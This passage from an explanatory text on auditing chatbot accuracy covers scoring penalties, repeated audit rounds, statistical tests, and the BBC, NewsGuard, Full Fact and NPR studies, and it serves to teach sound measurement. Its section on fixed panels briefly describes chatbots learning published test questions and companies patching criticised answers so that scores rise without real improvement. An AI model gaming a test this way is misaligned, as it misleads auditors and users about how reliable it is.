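Fable 5.1 gets nine more questions right but 17 more wrong, so it scores lower on the index. These standings do not include two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked them first and second for accuracy. With a hallucination rate of 59%, Astra would have to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to match Gemini's score of 54.

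As with SimpleQA, the models' ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The index subtracts one point, but Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract half a point. Fable 5.1 would then score about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56, a difference too small to rank them using rounded figures.

The right penalty depends on the subject. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *w* points and a model has a chance *q* of being right. If it answers, it earns *q* − *w*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is better than the zero for abstaining only if

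*q* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may be sensible for a quiz, but hardly anyone would accept it for a drug dose. To reward answers only when they are at least 95% likely to be right, the auditor has to set *w* at 19. Both models in the table would then score far below a program that never answered, which would score zero. The models might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty, so an auditor who uses one should include it there.

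Even with common scoring, no model led in every domain. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science. These results can help a lawyer or an engineer choose a model, but they don't show whether models know more about law than about health, because the program filtered the questions by difficulty and may have left harder ones in some domains than in others.

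### Comparing error rates between subjects

Averaged over all the models, chatbots failed 57% of the time on personal finance in Saturn's audit and only about 12% of the time on breaking news in the audit by Suzgun and colleagues. Differences in scoring could account for this gap. Saturn failed answers for leaving something out, while Suzgun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, whose answers can't be incomplete. Without the failures for incompleteness, the finance figure falls to about 25%. If the drop in accuracy that Suzgun and colleagues measured without answer options applied to their whole study, the news figure would rise to about 28%.

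These adjusted figures can't be ranked either, because the models and the difficulty of the questions still differ. The medical figure is even less comparable, because Tiller and colleagues tried to provoke bad answers.

To compare subjects fairly, an auditor would have to test the same products in the same week, with web search either on or off throughout. The questions in each subject should be an unfiltered random sample of what people actually ask. The chatbots should answer in their own words, since multiple-choice options help more in some subjects than in others.

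Each subject needs its own answer key, but the same grading labels can be used for all of them. Doctors could grade against clinical guidelines, tax advisers against the law on a given date, and journalists against what officials had announced by a given hour. Where experts disagree, as they do on high-temperature superconductivity, the key should list the main views. All the graders would sort answers into the same four groups: correct and complete, correct but incomplete, wrong, and unanswered. They would also need a common rule for which points to require, for example only those whose absence could change what the reader does. Otherwise, the model would look least reliable in the subject with the longest lists of required points.

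Questions may also be harder in one subject than in another, which the auditor can gauge by asking a good human source the same ones. Clauson and colleagues did this with Medscape, an ordinary drug database, which answered 82.5% of their questions. If a chatbot scores 70% on tax and 90% on news, while tax advisers score 72% and journalists 99%, the chatbot makes more mistakes about tax but comes closer to the professionals in that subject.

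## Repeating an audit over time

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of an auditor's 100 questions correctly in March and 82 in September. Events since March may have changed some of the right answers. The company may have replaced the model or its search tool. Or nothing may have changed, and the difference was due to chance.

### Three kinds of change

To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs a fixed panel of questions to ask in both rounds and a dated copy of every answer. The answer key needs dates too, because "Pope Francis" was the right answer to "Who is the Pope?" only until 21 April 2025.

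With a dated key, the auditor can mark the saved March answers again by September's facts. Suppose that only 74 of them are still right. The change in the score then splits into two parts:

82 − 80 = (74 − 80) + (82 − 74) = −6 + 8

The March answers scored 80 in March but would score 74 in September, because the world has changed. The September answers score 82, eight points higher. An auditor who compared only 80 with 82 would conclude that little had changed.

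Chatbots sometimes give outdated answers. In the EBU study of news answers, ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle named Francis as the current pope on 28 May 2025, three weeks after the election of Leo XIV. Two days later, Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS contained the same error. That answer also gave the date of Francis's death, so more recent search results would not have prevented the error.

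The eight-point gain in the example still combines the effects of changes to the model, its search tool and the pages it can find. Companies often keep older models available for a while through the API, though rarely on the public website, so the auditor can ask the old and new models the September questions on the same day. If the new model does better even with web search switched off, the search tool can't explain the whole gain.

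Repeated runs on the same day show how much the answers vary by chance. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of being right on every question, it will be right in one run and wrong in the other on about 32% of questions, so a changed answer is weak evidence of an update. Five runs per question in each round are much more informative. If a chatbot's chance of being right stayed at 50%, it would go from five right answers in one round to five wrong ones in the next on only about one question in a thousand.

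### Full Fact's daily questions

The charity Full Fact has begun to collect this kind of data. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They used the five criteria from the charity's original plan, including timeliness and consistency.

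Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Several models also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Prescriptions, for instance, are free everywhere in the United Kingdom except England. An answer key for such questions needs to specify a place as well as a date. This kind of error can persist for weeks, so a chatbot can answer consistently and still mislead Scottish users.

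If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the cause could be an update or chance. Asking the question daily for ten weeks helps to show which. Suppose the chatbot gives 35 wrong and 35 right answers. If all the wrong answers come first, something almost certainly changed in the middle, and the auditor can date the change to within a day. If the answers vary at random, the auditor would expect about 35 switches between right and wrong. A spell of only two or three wrong days is harder to interpret, and asking the question several times on each of those days would help.

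Daily questioning is much less useful for estimating overall accuracy. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions total 1,540 per chatbot, but if they are as correlated as in Miller's example, they provide only about as much information as answers to 64 independent questions.

### Testing the difference between two rounds

Most auditors can't question a chatbot every day, so they have to compare two rounds. If both rounds use the same 200 questions, each question falls into one of four groups.

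| | Second round: right | Second round: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: right | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| First round: wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Accuracy has risen from 70% to 76%. The 172 questions with the same result both times reveal nothing about the direction of change. Of the other 28, which make up 14% of the panel, 20 turned right and 8 turned wrong. If the chatbot had not improved, each of the 28 would have been equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from an even one. With *b* questions turning right and *c* turning wrong,

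χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (20 − 8)² / 28 = 5.1

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02). With so few changed answers, calculating the exact probability of the split is safer, and this gives *p* ≈ 0.04. The net gain is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny.

An auditor who asked 200 new questions in the second round and got the same scores would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points and could not rule out chance.

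The panel's advantage shrinks if the chatbot's answers are unstable. If 40 questions had changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, the net gain would still be 12 questions, but χ² would fall to 2.1 and *p* would rise to about 0.15. Asking each question several times per round and comparing its average scores between rounds removes much of this noise. Even a clear result shows only that the scores differ, since McNemar's test can't distinguish a better model from an easier answer key or a more lenient grader.

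### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in December 2024, and again in May and June 2025 as part of the EBU study. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in the first round and 37% of 237 in the second. If the answers were independent, the margin of error for this 14-point fall would be about 8 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The study's headline figure of 45% is not comparable with the 51%, because it comes from 22 broadcasters in 14 languages.

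The versions of the products changed between the rounds, however.

| Assistant | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Enterprise (GPT-4o) | Free (GPT-4o) |
| Copilot | Pro | Free |
| Gemini | Standard | Free (2.5 Flash) |
| Perplexity | Pro | Free |

Three of the four assistants were tested in a paid version in the first round and a free one in the second. In Saturn's later audit of financial questions, free models failed more often than paid ones. If that was also true of news in 2025, the switch hid part of the improvement. The BBC's questions also changed, because the second round combined the 30 core questions with some of the BBC's own, and the EBU acknowledges small differences in method and definitions. If the new questions were easier, they exaggerated the improvement, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which effect was larger. Testing both the paid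 and free versions in the second round would have shown whether the switch hid any improvement.

The progress was also uneven. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini improved most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The share with significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The clearest improvement was in separating opinion from fact, where significant issues fell from 12% to 3%.

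The graders' standards may also change between rounds. Journalists who have seen hundreds of chatbot errors may become stricter or get used to the faults. The auditor can check by mixing 50 answers from the first round, each with its original date, among the new ones without telling the graders which are old. If the old answers now get worse grades, part of any apparent decline comes from the grading.

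### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported the opposite trend in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The ten leading chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

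The refusals greatly affect what the figures mean. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18 of every 100 cases, declined to answer in 31 and refuted it in 51. A year later they repeated it in 35, refuted it in 65 and never declined. The false share of all responses nearly doubled, but among the prompts the chatbots answered, it rose only from 26% to 35%. Whether they got worse depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a refutation earns one point and repeating the claim loses *w* points, the scores are 51 − 18*w* and 65 − 35*w*. The later chatbots score higher if *w* is below about 0.8.

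NewsGuard announced in a press release that the "average fail rate doubles". But its monthly reports had counted refusals as failures, and by that definition the rate fell from 49% to 35%, as the company mentions further down in the same release (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard has a commercial interest in how people read these figures, because it sells data for fine-tuning AI models and for their safeguards, and evidence that chatbots rely on poor sources could bring it more customers. To its credit, it published the refusal figures that readers need to calculate the rate the other way.

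The choice of months also matters. The July 2024 figures in the table come from the first edition of the audit (NewsGuard, 2024), the June 2025 figures from *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), and the July 2025 figures from *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025).

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
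| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two August audits but fell by a third between the two July audits. After NewsGuard switched to quarterly rounds, its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28%. That is slightly below the first figure, so the series shows no clear upward trend in false answers. The disappearance of refusals is a more consistent change.

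The rates swing so much because a round covers only about ten claims, all from the current news. In June 2025, 11 chatbots answered 30 prompts each, for a total of 330 answers. One claim, that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, misled six of the 11. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.2, the 17-point rise between the two Augusts has a margin of error of about 18 points. NewsGuard suggested that chatbots did better in July 2025 than in June because there was less breaking news.

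NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists an innocent prompt, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and one that imitates a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. All three are worth testing, but a rate that combines them does not show how often a curious reader gets a false answer.

NewsGuard blames the rise in false answers on web search, through which chatbots pick up unreliable pages. This is plausible, but *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025 companies both gave chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer prompts. A chatbot that declines less often will produce more false answers even if its information is no worse. The auditor could separate the two effects by testing the same claims with search on and off and counting refusals in both cases. The Decoder reported that Perplexity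 refuted every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of the claims tested a year later. Fewer refusals can't explain that decline, though the two audits used different claims.

### Why fixed panels wear out

NewsGuard needs new claims for every round because it tests how chatbots handle fresh falsehoods. A fixed panel of questions avoids swings in difficulty between rounds but loses value over time, because the questions may leak into training data or onto web pages the chatbot can search. Full Fact published its 22 questions and model answers, which lets anyone check them but also lets companies prepare for the next round.

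Companies can also fix the specific answers that an auditor criticises. After NPR showed Microsoft a list of queries that Bing's AI summaries had failed on, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. Google told NPR that it had updated some of its responses. Someone who repeated the test a month later would find fewer errors, but would not know whether the products had improved on anything else.

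Some questions become too easy. "Who is the Pope?" was a good test of timeliness in May 2025, but a model trained a year later can answer it from memory. A panel from 2025 also contains nothing about the events and laws of 2026, so it gradually stops representing what people ask.

The usual remedy is to replace part of the panel in each round, as statistical offices do with the households in their employment surveys. With 200 questions, the auditor might keep 150 and draw 50 new ones by the same rules. The 150 shared questions measure the change since the last round. The auditor can also compare the chatbot's scores on the old and new questions, which should be about equal. If it scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new, it has probably learned the old ones, unless the new ones happen to be harder. With only 50 new questions, a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be chance,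 so the auditor may have to combine several rounds to detect a smaller one.

An auditor can follow a chatbot for years, even after replacing every original question, by adding up the changes measured on questions shared between rounds. The margin of error grows with each step. If each step has a margin of about 6 points, the total after four steps has a margin of about 12. To check the total, the auditor can keep 50 questions unpublished and unchanged for the whole period. Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews twice and found that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Both rounds used public questions, with no new ones to show whether part of the rise came from earlier exposure to the questions.

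### Planting errors in Wikipedia

Repeated questions can also show how long a source takes to correct an error. The Britannica still printed the story of Galileo and the Leaning Tower 23 years after Lane Cooper refuted it. Wikipedia's readers can correct a mistake within minutes, and two researchers planted mistakes to measure how often they do.

In 2004, Alexander Halavais, a communications researcher at the University at Buffalo, made 13 false changes to Wikipedia articles. One credited the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* with an Oscar for film editing. Volunteers removed all 13 within about three hours.

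Halavais made all 13 changes from one account. Wikipedia lists every edit an account has made, so a volunteer who noticed one false change could find the other 12 in a minute. The 13 corrections might therefore be the result of a single discovery, in which case they don't show that Wikipedia corrects nearly everything quickly.

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, avoided most of this problem in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He inserted 36 false claims into articles about philosophers of the past, a few at a time and from different internet addresses. Volunteers corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. Magnus then removed the rest, so his experiment can't show how long they would have survived, but it does show that Halavais's result was far too optimistic for small, plausible errors in scattered articles. With 36 claims on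 a single subject, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points before allowing for differences between subjects.

Both researchers deceived volunteers, as the proxies at reference desks deceived librarians. But a proxy's question wastes only the librarian's time, while a planted error can mislead any reader who opens the article. Wikipedia's rules treat the deliberate insertion of false information as vandalism, whatever the motive. Magnus limited the harm by choosing minor claims about dead people and setting a two-day deadline, but he could not correct an error that a student had already copied into an essay.

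The objection is stronger now because other websites copy Wikipedia and AI companies train models on its text, so a planted error could persist long after its author deletes it from Wikipedia. To plant an error for a chatbot that searches the web, an auditor would have to publish false pages, as propagandists do.

### Using falsehoods that already exist

An auditor can avoid this harm by asking chatbots about false claims that people are already spreading. From February 2026, Full Fact asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about many of the claims it was checking. It asked shortly before publishing each fact check and again afterward, to see whether the fact check had improved the answers.

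In the first five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors. Thirty-three came from questions asked before publication. Many entries name more than one model, so the list covers about 60 wrong answers. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. The other six errors came after publication, and in five of them at least one model repeated its earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok dropped a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but now denied that he was the mayor of New York.

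If Full Fact asked all 33 questions again and its list is complete, only six of the 60 or so wrong answers were still wrong. That would be a much better record than Wikipedia's in Magnus's experiment, but part of the improvement may be chance, because Full Fact's list starts from answers that were wrong the first time. If a chatbot gets a question right half the time, half of its wrong answers will be right on the next attempt even without a fact check. Asking each question five times before publication would show how many corrections to expect by chance. Some corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is better evidence that the articles helped.

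The 39 errors also can't be converted into an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't give the number of claims it tested. Einbinder's catalogue of faults in the Britannica has the same weakness.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through the API, and reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The first point is fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. The second proves little, because Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. If a model cannot open the link, its description of the content is a guess. The answer should disclose this, but a wrong guess is a different failure from mistaking a fake for a real picture or video.

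NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard's staff typed the 30 questions into the chatbots, with web search available, and NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks.

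NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery. NPR classed mixed answers as "muddled", not as successes. For instance, Meta AI's answer to one question attributed a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, and expressed doubt about it only in the sixth paragraph.

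NPR also tested ordinary search engines, which most audits of chatbots leave out. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false claim. This standard was generous to the search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass even if most readers would have clicked on another. The chatbots still had a lower rate of complete failure than the search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries refuted the claims most of the time, while Bing's usually did not.

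NewsGuard's July 2025 audit and NPR's later test both found that chatbots succeeded 75% of the time. NewsGuard reported this as a 25% fail rate, while NPR's headline called the performance surprisingly good. The two tests are not equivalent, because NPR left out the prompts that imitate a propagandist, and some of its narratives were seven months old, long enough for fact checks to appear. Timing also helps to explain why Full Fact found so many errors. It asked its first question just before publishing its own fact check, when a chatbot could often find little except the false claim.

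NPR asked its questions only in English. One was about a Taiwanese petition for the president's resignation, and ChatGPT's answer traced the reported number of signatures to Chinese state media. NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin about a similar petition, and the answer cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false signature count. The difference could come from the chatbot or the language.

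These tests could also measure how long chatbots keep repeating false claims without planting any. An auditor could pick new false claims as they appear and ask every chatbot about each one several times a day until the false answers stop. The auditor could then report the share of chatbots still repeating a claim after two days, a week or a month, along with the dates fact checks came out. Running the same queries through a search engine each day would also help the auditor tell whether a chatbot was slow to correct itself or the correction was not yet online.
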